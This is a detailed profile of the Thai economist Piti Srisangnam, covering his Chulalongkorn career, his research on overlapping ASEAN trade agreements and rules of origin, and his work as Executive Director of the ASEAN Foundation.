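# Piti Srisangnam: economist and Executive Director of the ASEAN Foundation

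## Training and university career, 2002 to 2022

Piti Srisangnam (ปิติ ศรีแสงนาม) is a Thai economist who works on trade and economic integration in Southeast Asia. He has taught at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok since 2002 and has held senior posts at two of its research centres, for European and Southeast Asian affairs. On 1 January 2023 he became Executive Director of the ASEAN Foundation in Jakarta, which runs education, youth, culture and community programmes to raise awareness of ASEAN among its people. Thais go by their given names even in formal writing, so the press usually calls him "Dr Piti".

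### ASEAN and the 2015 deadline

ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, is a regional body of eleven states. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded it in Bangkok in 1967. Brunei, Vietnam, Laos, Myanmar and Cambodia had joined by 1999, and Timor-Leste followed in 2025, so ASEAN had ten members from 2002 to 2022. Its governments decide by consensus, and it has no court or parliament that can overrule them.

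In 2003 ASEAN's leaders agreed to build an ASEAN Community with three pillars: politics and security, the economy, and society and culture. The economic pillar is the ASEAN Economic Community (AEC), a project for freer movement of goods, services, investment and skilled labour among the members. The leaders first aimed for 2020 and in 2007 moved the date up to 2015. Members were already cutting tariffs on one another's goods under the older ASEAN Free Trade Area (AFTA), and the AEC was meant to cover what tariff cuts did not. Its 2007 plan had four aims: a single market and production base, a more competitive region, a smaller gap between richer and poorer members, and closer ties to the world economy.

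The plan called for much less integration than the European Union's. It included no common currency or common tariff against outsiders, and only skilled workers were to move more freely, mainly through mutual recognition arrangements, under which one country accepts a professional qualification from another. Governments declared the AEC established at the end of 2015, with much of the work on services and regulation still to do.

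Thai universities had reason to care about the part on professions because they train the doctors and engineers it covers. Karuna Namphon (2013) asked the economist Suthiphand Chirathivat, then head of Chulalongkorn University's ASEAN Studies Center, about this in *บทสัมภาษณ์ ดร. สุทธิพันธ์ จิราธิวัฒน์*, a Thai-language interview for a Chulalongkorn journal. Suthiphand thought Thailand had started late, and recalled a study in which Chulalongkorn students said they knew nothing about ASEAN. He described ASEAN as a growing body of rules that would surround people's working lives, and he expected graduates to look for jobs across the region. In his view, universities were responsible for students and the general public, while ministries and companies could look after the business side.

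Many institutions opened ASEAN studies centres at about the same time. The journal article *From Southeast Asian Studies to ASEAN Studies* cites an ASEAN Foundation count of 18 by November 2013, and records later ones at Josai University in Japan (2015) and in Shillong, India (2016).

According to Suthiphand, the university council approved Chulalongkorn's own centre in about 2011. An earlier survey had found lecturers working on ASEAN in law, economics, political science, the arts faculty and several research institutes, so the centre's first job was simply to know who was doing what and to answer questions about it.

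### Education and posts

According to the ASEAN Foundation's *Our Team* page, Piti took an M.A. in International Economics and Finance at Chulalongkorn and a Ph.D. in "Economics and Commerce" at the University of Melbourne. The biography printed with his article *Thailand, ASEAN and RCEP* (2022) lists the doctorate's field as economics. The difference is probably trivial, because Melbourne's faculty was for years called Economics and Commerce.

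Neither biography gives his first degree, his thesis title or the year of either postgraduate degree. The economics index RePEc lists Melbourne's Department of Economics beside Chulalongkorn as an affiliation under *Piti Srisangnam*, again without dates or a thesis. It is therefore unclear whether he already had the doctorate when he began teaching in 2002 or earned it afterwards.

He has taught in Chulalongkorn's Faculty of Economics, which the university established in 1970. According to both biographies, he has taught international economics to bachelor's and master's students. The Foundation's biography also lists ASEAN studies, and the 2022 biography also lists microeconomics.

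His first administrative post, from 2010 to 2012, was Deputy Director for Academic Affairs at Chulalongkorn University's Centre for European Studies. The Centre opened in October 1997 as the successor to a teaching programme that the European Commission had funded since 1993. In 2012 he took the same title at the ASEAN Studies Center, a small change of subject for an economist of integration, since people compare ASEAN most often with the EU. Both biographies say he became the Center's Director in 2013.

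That last date is hard to reconcile with other documents. The heading of Karuna Namphon's interview of 20 November 2013 lists Suthiphand as the Center's director. The programme for a lecture at Chulalongkorn, IRASEC's *Is China really "The Middle Kingdom"?* (2019), still lists him as Executive Director, as does a report on the Center's eighth annual conference by CKGSB, a Beijing business school. Thai PBS World's *COVID-19 and ASEAN Declaration*, an interview from the pandemic, introduces Piti as the Center's "Director of academic affairs". Outside sources do not match the biographies until 2022, when Piti's July article and a September newspaper report, The Star's *Experts plot win-win strategy for Thailand amid China-US 'Cold War'* (2022), both give his title as Director.

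Piti may have risen in 2013 from deputy director to director of academic affairs, under Suthiphand as executive director, and the biographies may have later shortened his title. In that case, he may have taken over the whole Center between the pandemic interview and the middle of 2022. Or the Center may have had two directors all along, one for general management and outside relations and one for academic work, both of whom could fairly use the title. The first explanation seems likelier because the 2013 interview lists Suthiphand simply as director, but neither biography explains the arrangement, so the conflict remains unresolved. It is reasonably safe to say that Piti held a senior academic post at the Center from 2012 to 2022 and was calling himself its Director by the end.

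### What the ASEAN Studies Center did

The Center opened to the public with an exhibition that included an address by Surin Pitsuwan, the Thai politician who was ASEAN's Secretary-General until the end of 2012. The *Gazette* of Chulalongkorn University describes the exhibition and other early events, including a seminar called "ASEAN Beyond 2015" and a series on what the ASEAN Community would mean for seven professions. The stated purpose was to prepare Thai society for the changes of the following three years. Most of the five strategies listed in the *Gazette* concern producing and sharing knowledge, and one is to develop policies for handling change in ASEAN.

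Suthiphand told Karuna Namphon that the Center had received 82 million baht (about US$2.6 million at the time) in government funds the previous year and expected about as much again. More than half of the money went to 76 scholarships for students from other ASEAN countries to take master's and doctoral degrees at Chulalongkorn, in any field from medicine to the humanities.

Exchanges took another large share. In one year the Center sent 400 Chulalongkorn students abroad in eight trips and received about 500 from nine ASEAN countries, in three groups that stayed for ten days each. It also offered 100 grants for lecturer exchanges. Ten-day visits allow only limited study, and Suthiphand planned to cut the student numbers the following year and put more into research and better conferences.

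The Center mostly supported researchers who were already at work. Suthiphand's main example was energy, for which Thailand relies heavily on imports. The Center supported engineers and younger economists at the university who were studying a regional energy plan, and linked them with the officials drafting one at the ASEAN Secretariat. It also had projects on competition law, decentralisation and the region's exposure to the global financial crisis. Suthiphand sorted the output by whether policymakers in ASEAN took it up or whether it appeared in an international journal or book. The Center had also spent more than a year compiling a database of writing on ASEAN from every discipline, which held just over 5,000 items.

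The Center was to hold a meeting on transport links between ASEAN and India the week after the interview, with support from Thailand's foreign ministry. It also worked with a national disaster centre after a typhoon struck the Philippines that month.

The Center's most regular product was a conference, Chula-ASEAN Week, which began in 2012, judging by the numbering of later years. At the sixth, held on 1 to 4 August 2017, in ASEAN's fiftieth year, Joefe Santarita, dean of the Asian Center at the University of the Philippines, reviewed the association's successes and frustrations over five decades. Chulalongkorn University (2018) announced three partners for the seventh, from 31 July to 3 August 2018: the Secretariat of the House of Representatives, King Prajadhipok's Institute, which trains and advises Thai legislators, and the International Institute for Trade and Development. Its theme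 was the road from Singapore's ASEAN summit to Thailand's, as Thailand was about to take over the chair from Singapore. The eighth was also a "Parliamentary ASEAN Community Forum", with Xiang Bing, dean of CKGSB, as keynote speaker.

Outside that series, the Center held single events with other units of the university. One was a symposium on 19 to 21 August 2015. Its call for papers, *Social and Sustainability Sciences in the ASEAN Community* (2015), lists five hosts at Chulalongkorn, including the School of Agricultural Resources and the Center for Peace and Conflict Studies. On 9 and 10 July 2018, the two centres at which Piti had served jointly held an *International Conference on "Sustainability of Regional Integration in the EU and ASEAN"*, with a subtitle that referred to "a period of weakening multilateralism".

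By 2022 the Center, which had been telling nurses and architects about job openings ten years earlier, had turned to even darker subjects. *Chula-ASEAN's Day Seminar* (2022), a notice from the Japan-ASEAN Integration Fund (JAIF), gives the programme for that year's week, 15 to 17 August. The week opened with a seminar called "Whither ASEAN in a Deeply Troubled World?" and then covered conflict management and the unarmed protection of civilians.

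It is difficult to say how much of this was Piti's own work. The person in charge of academic affairs would normally be responsible for research and conferences. But the fullest accounts of the early years, the *Gazette* and Karuna Namphon's interview, present the plans as Suthiphand's, and the state provided the budget. The scholarships, the database and the energy project are best credited to the Center as a whole.

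### Broadcasting, the press and awards

According to the ASEAN Foundation's biography, Piti also hosts four radio programmes on current issues in ASEAN, but it does not name the programmes or their stations. The *Gazette* reports that the Center's experts wrote regularly for *Krungthep Turakij*, a Thai-language business daily, in the run-up to 2015. Piti may well have been one of them, since he was deputy director for academic affairs from 2012, but the *Gazette* does not name the experts.

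Thai PBS World, the English-language service of Thailand's public broadcaster, interviewed Piti on how the ASEAN members were fighting COVID-19 together. In September 2022 he spoke at a seminar in Thailand on the problems of the Asia-Pacific. According to a report from the Bangkok newspaper *The Nation*, carried by *The Star*, he described a new world order around two powers, the United States and China, whose competition for economic influence was producing conflicting treaties and regulations. Countries that trade with both therefore have to worry about whose rules to follow, a problem close to the subject of his academic work.

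The Foundation's biography lists two honours from his last years at the Center. In 2019 he received the "Rising Star" award of the Royal Thai Government Scholarships Association, a body for people who have studied on state scholarships. The award suggests that the Thai government paid for part of his education, quite possibly Melbourne, but the biography does not confirm this. In 2021 he won a Dongfang scholarship to spend one semester as a visiting scholar at Peking University. China was admitting very few foreigners that year, and the biography does not specify whether he spent the semester in Beijing.

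In October 2022 the university's international office congratulated Piti on his three-year term in Jakarta in *Assoc. Prof. Piti Srisangnam, Ph.D. being appointed Executive Director* (2022). Sineenat Sermcheep, a fellow economist and one of his co-authors, now directs the ASEAN Studies Center. Chulalongkorn University's *Areas of Expertise* (2025), dated November, still lists Piti as an associate professor, with international economics as his first field. His "other areas" are the history of Siam in the Ayutthaya and early Bangkok periods, and American graphic novels.

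## Research on ASEAN economic integration

In his research on ASEAN, Piti examines how the region's trade agreements fit together and whether ordinary firms gain from them. Between 2013 and 2016 he published three studies on this with co-authors, mostly colleagues at Chulalongkorn. His name comes last on each, and it is hard to judge how much of the work is his.

### From AFTA to 2030

*The 2030 Architecture of Association of Southeast Asian Nations Free Trade Agreements*, by Suthiphand Chirathivat and Piti Srisangnam, is the broadest of the three. The Asian Development Bank Institute, a think tank in Tokyo, published the 46-page paper in April 2013, when ASEAN had less than three years left to complete the AEC.

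The paper starts with AFTA's success in cutting tariffs. ASEAN's governments set up the free trade area in 1992. An ASEAN Secretariat presentation of March 2013, published by JTTRI, a Japanese transport research institute, puts the average tariff among the six older members at 0.95%, down from 12% in 1992. By 2010 those six had abolished duties on 99% of product categories for trade within ASEAN. Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam had until 2015 to do the same.

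The ASEAN Economic Community (AEC) required reforms that were harder than cutting tariffs. Border inspections, licences for foreign nurses and limits on foreign ownership of banks each fall under a different ministry and a different law. Economists call this kind of work "deepening" integration, while "widening" means signing agreements with more partners.

At the same time, ASEAN as a group was making free trade agreements with outside partners, known as ASEAN+1 agreements. The first, with China, took effect in 2004. Agreements with Japan followed in 2009, and with South Korea, India, and Australia and New Zealand together in 2010. Individual members also signed their own. *Survey on the Use of Free Trade Agreements in Thailand* (Suksri, Sermcheep and Srisangnam, 2015) counts 11 agreements to which Thailand was party by 2013: AFTA, the five ASEAN+1 agreements, and bilateral ones with China,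 India, Australia, Japan and Peru. Some of the bilateral agreements were narrow. The one with India started with 83 items, and the one with China covered only farm and fishery goods.

Chirathivat and Srisangnam saw these parallel efforts as a major challenge for ASEAN. The efforts could conflict because ASEAN has no common external tariff, so each member can sign its own deals with outsiders, and each deal gives that country's firms terms that firms in neighbouring countries lack. Outside deals also reduce the advantage that AFTA gives members, because once Chinese parts enter Thailand duty-free, Malaysian parts lose their tariff advantage there. Members must also rely on the same trade officials to negotiate all the agreements, and the poorer members have few such officials.

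There is also a good case for the opposing view, because ASEAN's factories assemble many goods from Chinese, Japanese and Korean parts and sell them outside the region. Low-tariff access to those countries may therefore be worth more to them than a more integrated ASEAN market. Suthiphand had made part of this case in *ASEAN Initiatives to Broaden Free Trade Agreements with East Asia* (2012). He argued that a larger trade bloc brings its members larger gains, at the expense of countries outside it, and that one region-wide agreement would impose more discipline than many bilateral ones. At the time, China backed an agreement among ASEAN, China, Japan and South Korea, while Japan proposed a rival one that added India, Australia and New Zealand. Suthiphand wanted ASEAN to keep leading, but he warned that many regional initiatives had failed because the institutions to carry them out were weak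 or missing.

The 2013 paper concludes that ASEAN should form a clear picture of how its agreements will fit together by 2030. This advice is fairly modest, but it extends further than ASEAN's plan for the AEC, which ran only to 2015.

### Rules of origin

Much of the trouble with overlapping agreements comes from rules of origin, the tests that decide whether a product counts as coming from a member country. Without them, a Chinese factory could ship goods through Singapore, which charges almost no tariffs, and on to Thailand at AFTA's rates. Each agreement has its own tests. Under AFTA, a product generally qualifies if 40% of its value comes from ASEAN, or if processing there moves it into a different tariff category. ASEAN's agreement with India generally requires both a 35% share and a change of category. Economists call these overlapping rules a "noodle bowl", and Chirathivat and Srisangnam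 cite Richard Baldwin's study of how East Asia might manage it.

An illustration, with invented figures, shows how the tangle can cost money. A Thai firm exports blenders at $100 each to a country whose normal tariff on them is 10%. Of the $100, $30 is Thai value, $15 pays for Malaysian plastic parts and $55 pays for a Chinese motor. The country has two agreements that cover Thailand:

- Its bilateral agreement with Thailand has removed the tariff on blenders, but only for goods with 40% of their value from the two countries. The blender has 30% and fails.
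- Its agreement with ASEAN also asks for 40% but counts value from any ASEAN member. The blender has 45% and passes. This agreement, however, has cut the tariff only to 5%.

The importer therefore pays $5 on every blender, although one agreement sets the tariff at zero. If the exporter never applies for the ASEAN certificate, the importer pays the full $10. The firm could switch to a Thai motor and qualify for zero, but this wouldn't be worthwhile if that motor cost over $5 more than the Chinese one. A single agreement among all the countries involved would solve the problem by counting the Chinese motor too.

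### Which agreements Thai exporters used

In mid-2013, Piyawan Suksri, Sineenat Sermcheep and Piti surveyed 85 manufacturers and 19 service firms in Thailand, and in September they interviewed officials and industry representatives. An exporter must obtain a certificate of origin for the buyer to pay a lower tariff, so the researchers asked who applied for certificates and what stopped the rest. The Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA), a policy institute in Jakarta, published the results.

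Suksri and colleagues also reproduce the Thai commerce ministry's figures for exports in 2012, which show how firms chose between overlapping agreements:

| Destination | Agreement | Eligible exports (US$ million) | Exports that used it (US$ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN | AFTA | 31,235 | 14,794 | 47% |
| China | ASEAN+1 | 13,997 | 11,287 | 81% |
| South Korea | ASEAN+1 | 3,821 | 2,131 | 56% |
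| Japan | Bilateral | 9,203 | 6,254 | 68% |
| Japan | ASEAN+1 | 7,626 | 56 | 1% |
| Australia | Bilateral | 8,008 | 4,857 | 61% |
| Australia | ASEAN+1 | 7,631 | 214 | 3% |
| India | Bilateral | 994 | 696 | 70% |
| India | ASEAN+1 | 4,790 | 1,385 | 29% |

Thai exporters to Japan and Australia hardly used the ASEAN agreements because Thailand's bilateral agreements had lower tariffs. Australia, for example, charged 5% on boys' swimming suits under its agreement with Thailand and 15% under its agreement with ASEAN. With India, however, twice as much trade took place under the ASEAN agreement as under the bilateral one, which covered few products. The value of a second agreement can therefore depend on what the first one leaves out.

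Across all agreements, exporters used a preference on 47% of eligible trade. That figure is probably too low, because the ministry counted many shipments to Japan and Australia twice, once under an ASEAN agreement and once under a bilateral one, although a shipment can use only one. If everything eligible under the two ASEAN agreements was also eligible under the bilateral ones, the true rate was about 57%. Exporters didn't need a preference for some of the remaining trade. A representative of Thailand's Electrical and Electronics Institute pointed out that a separate international agreement had already cut duties on electronics to zero, with no certificate required.

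In the survey, larger manufacturers were more likely to use trade agreements. All 24 large firms (more than 300 employees) used them, compared with 23 of 37 medium-sized firms and 5 of 16 small firms (50 employees or fewer). More small firms, 8 of 15, said they used certificates of origin, and the authors concluded that some did not realise that firms use trade agreements through these certificates. They may be right, but they also note that some certificates are unrelated to free trade agreements.

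Of the 24 small and medium-sized manufacturers that explained why they used no trade agreement, nine traded too little for it to be worthwhile, seven lacked information and seven used another scheme, usually tax privileges from Thailand's Board of Investment. Only two said they could not meet the rules of origin. This counts against the view that the noodle bowl is the chief problem but does not disprove it, since a firm that has never applied may not know whether its product would qualify. Among firms of all sizes, about a third said they had difficulty complying with more than one type of certificate. Only 4 of 14 small firms compared the schemes available for a given country, against 11 of 23 large ones.

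Interviewees also described more ordinary obstacles. Certificates cost an average of $7 to $23 in Thailand, but a car industry representative had paid $150 for one in Cambodia, and $450 for one that counted content from other member countries. A $450 certificate costs more than a tariff cut of five percentage points saves on a shipment worth less than $9,000. Exporters and Thai customs officers often disagreed about a product's tariff category. A customs official admitted that his department was under pressure to match the previous year's revenue, regardless of what the government had agreed abroad. The Bureau of Trade Preference, which issues certificates, complained that many companies sent messengers to collect them, so its advice never reached the staff who needed it.

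Service firms, which included hotels, restaurants and builders, used agreements least. None of the eight small and medium-sized firms used one. Three of the 11 large firms said they did, and one used certificates. These answers cover the goods that service firms import, such as a restaurant's ingredients, not the services they sell abroad.

The paper recommended online applications, the same fees in every partner country, and information sorted by product, all sensible responses to what firms reported. The sample is too small for its exact percentages to be reliable, especially for small firms. Of the manufacturers that answered the question on exports, 89% already exported directly, so small Thai firms in general probably use trade agreements even less than those in the sample.

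### Thai policy for small firms

The following year Piti returned to small firms, this time studying domestic policy. *Small and medium-sized enterprises in Thailand* (Turner, Sermcheep et al., 2016) examines how the Thai government has promoted these firms to develop the economy, and how well that has worked. Piti wrote it with Sineenat, Seksan Anantasirijkiat and the first author, Mark Turner of the University of Canberra.

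In 2002 the government founded an SME Development Bank, and the Ministry of Industry began a programme to encourage people to start businesses. The new bank and other state lenders provided small and medium-sized firms with 52 billion baht that year and 27 billion in 2003. In 2006 the Board of Investment approved 582 investment projects by such firms, worth about 30 billion baht.

Critics faulted the lending's effectiveness and the timing of approvals. The government had pushed state banks to make cheap, easy loans without carefully reviewing borrowers, and non-performing loans rose to 43% in 2006. Turner and colleagues still credit the state with an important role in the growth of small firms. They want a committed policy, closer work with the private sector, better coordination among the agencies involved and more government attention to the quality of the firms.

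Cheap credit does not deal with the obstacles that small manufacturers described in 2013. A loan may help a firm produce more, but it does not help the owner work out which certificate to ask for. The Board of Investment's tax privileges even reduce the need for trade agreements, because a firm that already imports its materials duty-free gains nothing from a lower tariff on them. A government that wants its small firms to trade with the region therefore has good reason to have its investment, industry and customs agencies work together. After he moved to the ASEAN Foundation, Piti began to support small firms in a more practical way.

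### RCEP and trade in services

By the time Suthiphand and Piti published their 2013 paper, ASEAN had begun to address the "noodle bowl" of overlapping trade agreements. In November 2012, its leaders and those of six partner countries agreed to negotiate the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP). An ERIA study, *Taking ASEAN+1 FTAs towards the RCEP*, found that the five ASEAN+1 agreements did too little to open trade in both goods and services, and that their different rules of origin kept firms from using them well.

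India left the talks on the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) in 2019. The other fifteen countries signed the agreement the next year, and it took effect in January 2022 with a common set of rules of origin. Manufacturers can count materials from any member country, so a Thai blender with a Chinese motor would now qualify for RCEP's tariff rate in Japan. But RCEP did not replace the older agreements, so exporters to Japan still have to compare the tariffs each agreement sets for their product.

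RCEP also covers trade in services such as transport, finance and medical care, where the main barriers are regulations rather than tariffs. Thai law, for instance, generally keeps foreigners from owning half or more of a company in most service industries. In *RCEP Services Liberalisation*, Serafica and Ramli (2022) call the way members list such restrictions RCEP's most significant advance on ASEAN's other agreements. A country with a "positive list" opens only the industries it names, while one with a "negative list" opens everything except what it names. Thailand began with a positive list and must switch to a negative one within six years of the agreement's start. The switch lets foreign firms see the restrictions in one place, but it does not by itself remove any, because a government can list every restriction it already has.

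The Asian Development Bank (ADB) held an online conference in 2022, *Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP)*, to discuss the new agreement with officials, researchers and businesses. Piti spoke in the session on services and investment on 3 May. *Assessment of services and investment provisions in RCEP* (Anukoonwattaka, 2022), a UN economist's presentation in the same session, described the agreement as an improvement on the ASEAN+1 agreements because it covers areas that they leave out. Piti's slides set trade within the rivalry between the United States and China, a theme he returned to at the Thai seminar that September. RCEP includes China but not the United States, one of Thailand's largest export markets, so it could only partly settle whose rules Thai companies would have to follow.

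He also wrote about RCEP for a general audience. His essay "Thailand, ASEAN and RCEP: Opportunities for Further Integration" appears in a 2022 collection on the agreement from CKGSB, a business school in Beijing.

### ASEAN integration in 2026

The date in the 2013 paper's title is now four years away, and ASEAN has widened considerably. It substantially concluded an upgrade of its agreement with China in 2024, adding the green and digital economies, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Southeast Asia's high level of trade agenda in 2024-2025* (2025). Nation Thailand's *ASEAN concludes DEFA talks to boost digital trade by 30% by 2030* (2026) reported that in June 2026 ASEAN was still pressing for ratification so that the upgrade could take effect that year. ASEAN also hoped to finish talks with Canada in 2026 and an upgrade with South Korea by 2027. It was starting a feasibility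 study with Japan on improving their 2009 agreement, which Thai exporters had hardly used.

The main recent step inside ASEAN is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI. Members signed it in Manila on 14 November 2026. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that they want it to start in early 2027, with digital payments, digital identities and electronic trade documents among the first projects. But *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) gives the legal start as 180 days after signing, which would be mid-May. The Department of Trade Negotiations of Thailand, one of the negotiating parties, forecasts that the agreement will raise the value of ASEAN's digital trade by up to 30% by 2030. Electronic documents, at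 least, would help with some of the paperwork that Thai firms complained about in 2013.

Trade among ASEAN members has hovered between a fifth and a quarter of their total trade for about two decades. Ang, Ng and colleagues (2026), economists at the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office in Singapore, compared ASEAN's trade integration with that of the European Union and ASEAN+3, and with the level they would expect given the members' economies. They describe trade and production links within ASEAN as shallow and attribute this to structural factors. Their assessment summarises a longer study, *ASEAN at a Crossroads* (2026), by Ng, Andhare and colleagues.

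ISIS Malaysia (2026), a think tank in Kuala Lumpur, reaches much the same view in a July policy paper. It finds that ASEAN members take part in global production mainly as assembly bases for markets elsewhere. Less than 15% of the foreign content in ASEAN's exports comes from other ASEAN countries. Non-tariff measures, such as licences, quotas and product standards, are also more common in ASEAN than in the world on average. Not all of these are protectionist, since they include food safety rules, but each can require another form or test from an exporter. Thai business representatives told Suksri, Sineenat and Piti in 2013 that such measures were replacing tariffs as trade barriers.

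Suthiphand and Piti were right to see a problem in pursuing both kinds of integration at once, although the 2026 findings do not show that outside agreements held ASEAN back. Countries that make similar goods for the same foreign customers might trade little with one another anyway. No one has settled the design they asked for, either. In *A Forward-Looking Framework for ASEAN Free Trade Agreement Strategy*, a chapter in an ERIA book on the AEC after 2025, Kim still recommends that ASEAN consolidate its members' separate agreements and align every outside deal with the AEC's aims.

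A newer view is that ASEAN may not need a single design. Korwatanasakul (2026), in *From Noodle Bowl to Layered Regionalism*, accepts that overlapping agreements burden small firms, which lack the staff to compare them, but argues that governments should manage the overlap rather than try to eliminate it. The Thai export figures for India support his argument, and those for Japan show how little a redundant agreement can add. ISIS Malaysia's short-term advice is for ASEAN to carry out the frameworks it already has and get more firms to use its existing trade agreements, which is close to what Piti and his co-authors recommended for Thailand in 2015.

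## Leading the ASEAN Foundation from 2023

### What the Foundation is

ASEAN's leaders agreed to create the Foundation at a meeting in Jakarta in November 1996. They thought people in Southeast Asia knew too little about ASEAN, had too little contact with one another and benefited too unevenly from the region's growth. The following year, ASEAN announced that the Foundation would address these problems through scholarships, fellowships and exchanges. Foreign ministers signed the founding agreement in Kuala Lumpur on 15 December 1997, at the summit for ASEAN's thirtieth anniversary. Indonesia gave the first US$1 million and chose the first director.

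The Foundation has its office in a building of the ASEAN Secretariat in South Jakarta. The Secretariat is ASEAN's civil service and helps the Secretary-General monitor whether members carry out their agreements. The members pay for it in equal annual shares. The Foundation is a non-profit organisation with its own legal personality that runs projects for the public and has to raise most of its own money. The *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) makes the Foundation accountable to the Secretary-General, who reports on it to the leaders' summit.

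A Board of Trustees governs the Foundation under an agreement that ASEAN (2000) revised in Bangkok. Each government appoints one trustee, now usually its ambassador to ASEAN. The Secretary-General and the Executive Director also have seats. The chair rotates every year in alphabetical order by country, so Piti worked under Cambodia's ambassador in 2023 and Indonesia's in 2024.

The board approves projects and the annual operating budget, and sets the Foundation's spending rules. The director manages daily work, hires staff, represents the Foundation and raises money within the board's guidelines. Piti can therefore propose a programme and find a company to pay for it, but he needs approval from the ambassadors on the board.

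### His appointment and the question of his term

Chulalongkorn University announced Piti's three-year appointment on 28 October 2022. He evidently succeeded Yang Mee Eng. A profile from ASEAN Foundation (2025) names Piti as Executive Director but also contains text left over from an earlier edition that gives her the same title.

According to the 2000 agreement, the board chooses the director through open recruitment among nationals of ASEAN countries, for a "non-renewable term of three years". Under that rule, Piti should have left at the end of December 2025, but he stayed. He visited another ASEAN body as Executive Director on 24 April 2026, according to ACSDSD's *ASEAN Foundation and ASEAN Center for Sustainable Development Studies and Dialogue* (2026). A Thai-language press release on newswit still gave him that title on 14 September, but neither document explains why he stayed beyond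 three years.

The rule may have changed. ASEAN's *Protocol Amending the Revised Memorandum of Understanding* altered the agreement in October 2015 and may have allowed a second term. The ASEAN Charter similarly lets two of the four deputy secretaries-general, those recruited openly on merit, serve another three years. If the Foundation now follows the same pattern, Piti could stay until the end of 2028. Alternatively, the board may have extended his first term while it looked for a successor. It is unconfirmed on what basis he stayed and whether he still holds the post in December 2026.

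### Six areas of work

In slides from October 2025, Piti divides the Foundation's work into six areas, which match the "pillars" in its annual reports. The table gives one programme for each area, with figures from the Foundation's *Annual Report 2023* (2025) and *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

| Area | Programme | Begun | Main funder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community building | eMpowering Youths Across ASEAN | 2018 | Maybank Foundation | 99 volunteers and 10 projects in 2024 |
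| Education and skills | ASEAN Data Science Explorers | 2017 | SAP | 26,298 young people trained in 2024 |
| Media | ASEAN LIVE Creators for Change | 2024 | TikTok | 20 video creators trained in 2024 |
| Environment and sustainable development | ASEAN Youth, Green Ideas and Innovations Seminar | 2024 | Heinrich Böll Stiftung | 100 participants in 2024 |
| Art and culture | KONNECT ASEAN | 2020 | South Korea | 7 exhibitions in four countries in 2023 |
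| Business, especially MSMEs | ASEAN Social Enterprise Development Programme | 2021 | SAP and TikTok | 30 enterprises supported in 2024 |

Piti inherited four of these six. In his message for 2023, he called the year one of "resilient consistency" because most programmes were continuing from earlier years. He also inherited the Model ASEAN Meeting, in which students play ministers and officials and negotiate a joint document. This programme is probably the closest to his old job of teaching ASEAN studies. More than 1,000 people applied for the 72 places at the 2023 edition with Japan.

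The programmes begun under him are mostly digital. The first, in 2023, recruited 28 social media influencers to post about ASEAN for six months. In 2024 the foundation and Microsoft started AI TEACH for ASEAN, which trained 2,610 educators by the end of the year. Those educators taught 75,329 students. The largest programme, AI Ready ASEAN, started late that year with money from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm.

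The areas differ greatly in size. The Foundation reported no environmental programme for 2023 and only the seminar in the table for 2024. Art and culture shrank after KONNECT ASEAN, a four-year programme, stopped appearing in the reports, leaving only a workshop on AI and the creative economy in 2024 for 22 people from ASEAN and South Korea.

Some of the Foundation's totals are also hard to rely on. The 2023 report lists over 170,000 visitors, online and in person, to that year's KONNECT ASEAN exhibitions, but only 140,000 for the whole period since 2020. Adding the 35,000 webinar participants brings the second figure to 175,000, so the 170,000 is probably a total for the whole programme. The report also lists 188,623 people trained in digital literacy among its results for 2023, while its text gives about the same number for all the years since 2021.

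Most of the figures count the people reached, not what they learned. An exception is a 2023 contest for young journalists, where the Foundation surveyed the 20 finalists before and after a five-day workshop. Their confidence in running a campaign rose from 62% to 90%. This is encouraging, but the group was small and greater confidence does not necessarily mean greater skill.

### The youth volunteers

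eMpowering Youths Across ASEAN (eYAA) sends young volunteers to work with charities and social enterprises in other parts of the region. The Foundation has run it since 2018 with the Maybank Foundation, the charitable arm of a Malaysian bank. Volunteers first train in project management, online and at a regional workshop. They then join a local organisation, which knows the community and has a project in mind.

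The projects vary widely. In 2023, eight volunteers in Malaysia cleared water hyacinth from a lake at a former tin mine and composted it, and 97 local people took part. That same year, twelve volunteers in Singapore helped a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities to turn discarded hotel soap into new bars, which benefited 27 people. In 2024, volunteers in a Cambodian village helped households plant trees that yield natural dyes for silk weaving.

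The 2023 round cost $578,875, or about $4,900 for each of its 118 volunteers. The Foundation counts 21,629 people who benefited, or about $27 each. The Malaysian and Singaporean projects account for only 124 of them, so the other eight projects must have averaged about 2,700 each. The Foundation presumably counts someone who hears a talk on recycling the same as someone who earns money from recycled soap.

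The sixth and latest group met at Chulalongkorn, Piti's old university, from 1 to 4 July 2026. It has 110 volunteers, up from 100, an increase the organisers attribute to Timor-Leste's entry into ASEAN. They are to carry out ten projects in eight countries. The Maybank Foundation offers each project team up to $25,000, according to a July 2026 release on ThaiPR.NET, and former volunteers can now apply for up to $2,500 for their own projects. At the launch Piti said that every project begins with a local organisation and that volunteers come as partners, not visitors. He described the programme's expansion to new host countries, Vietnam in the fifth round and Laos in the sixth, as deliberately careful.

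*Vice Minister for Foreign Affairs reaffirms Thailand’s support for youth participation* (2026), a press release from Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports 482 volunteers, 50 completed projects and 114,465 direct beneficiaries since 2018. These totals almost certainly leave out the 2026 group. The first three rounds had 293 volunteers and the fourth had 99, which leaves 90 for the fifth and none for the sixth. Including the new group, there have been about 592 volunteers.

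Piti did not start eYAA, but most of its work has taken place during his tenure. The three rounds from 2023 to 2025 account for about 307 of the 482 volunteers and roughly two-thirds of the people they helped.

### The Go Digital ASEAN House

In his slides, Piti groups the Foundation's digital programmes under what he calls the "Go Digital ASEAN House". Its four parts are literacy, economic opportunity, protection from scams, and wellbeing. The first two teach people to use digital tools and then to earn money with them, and the other two deal with the harm those tools can do.

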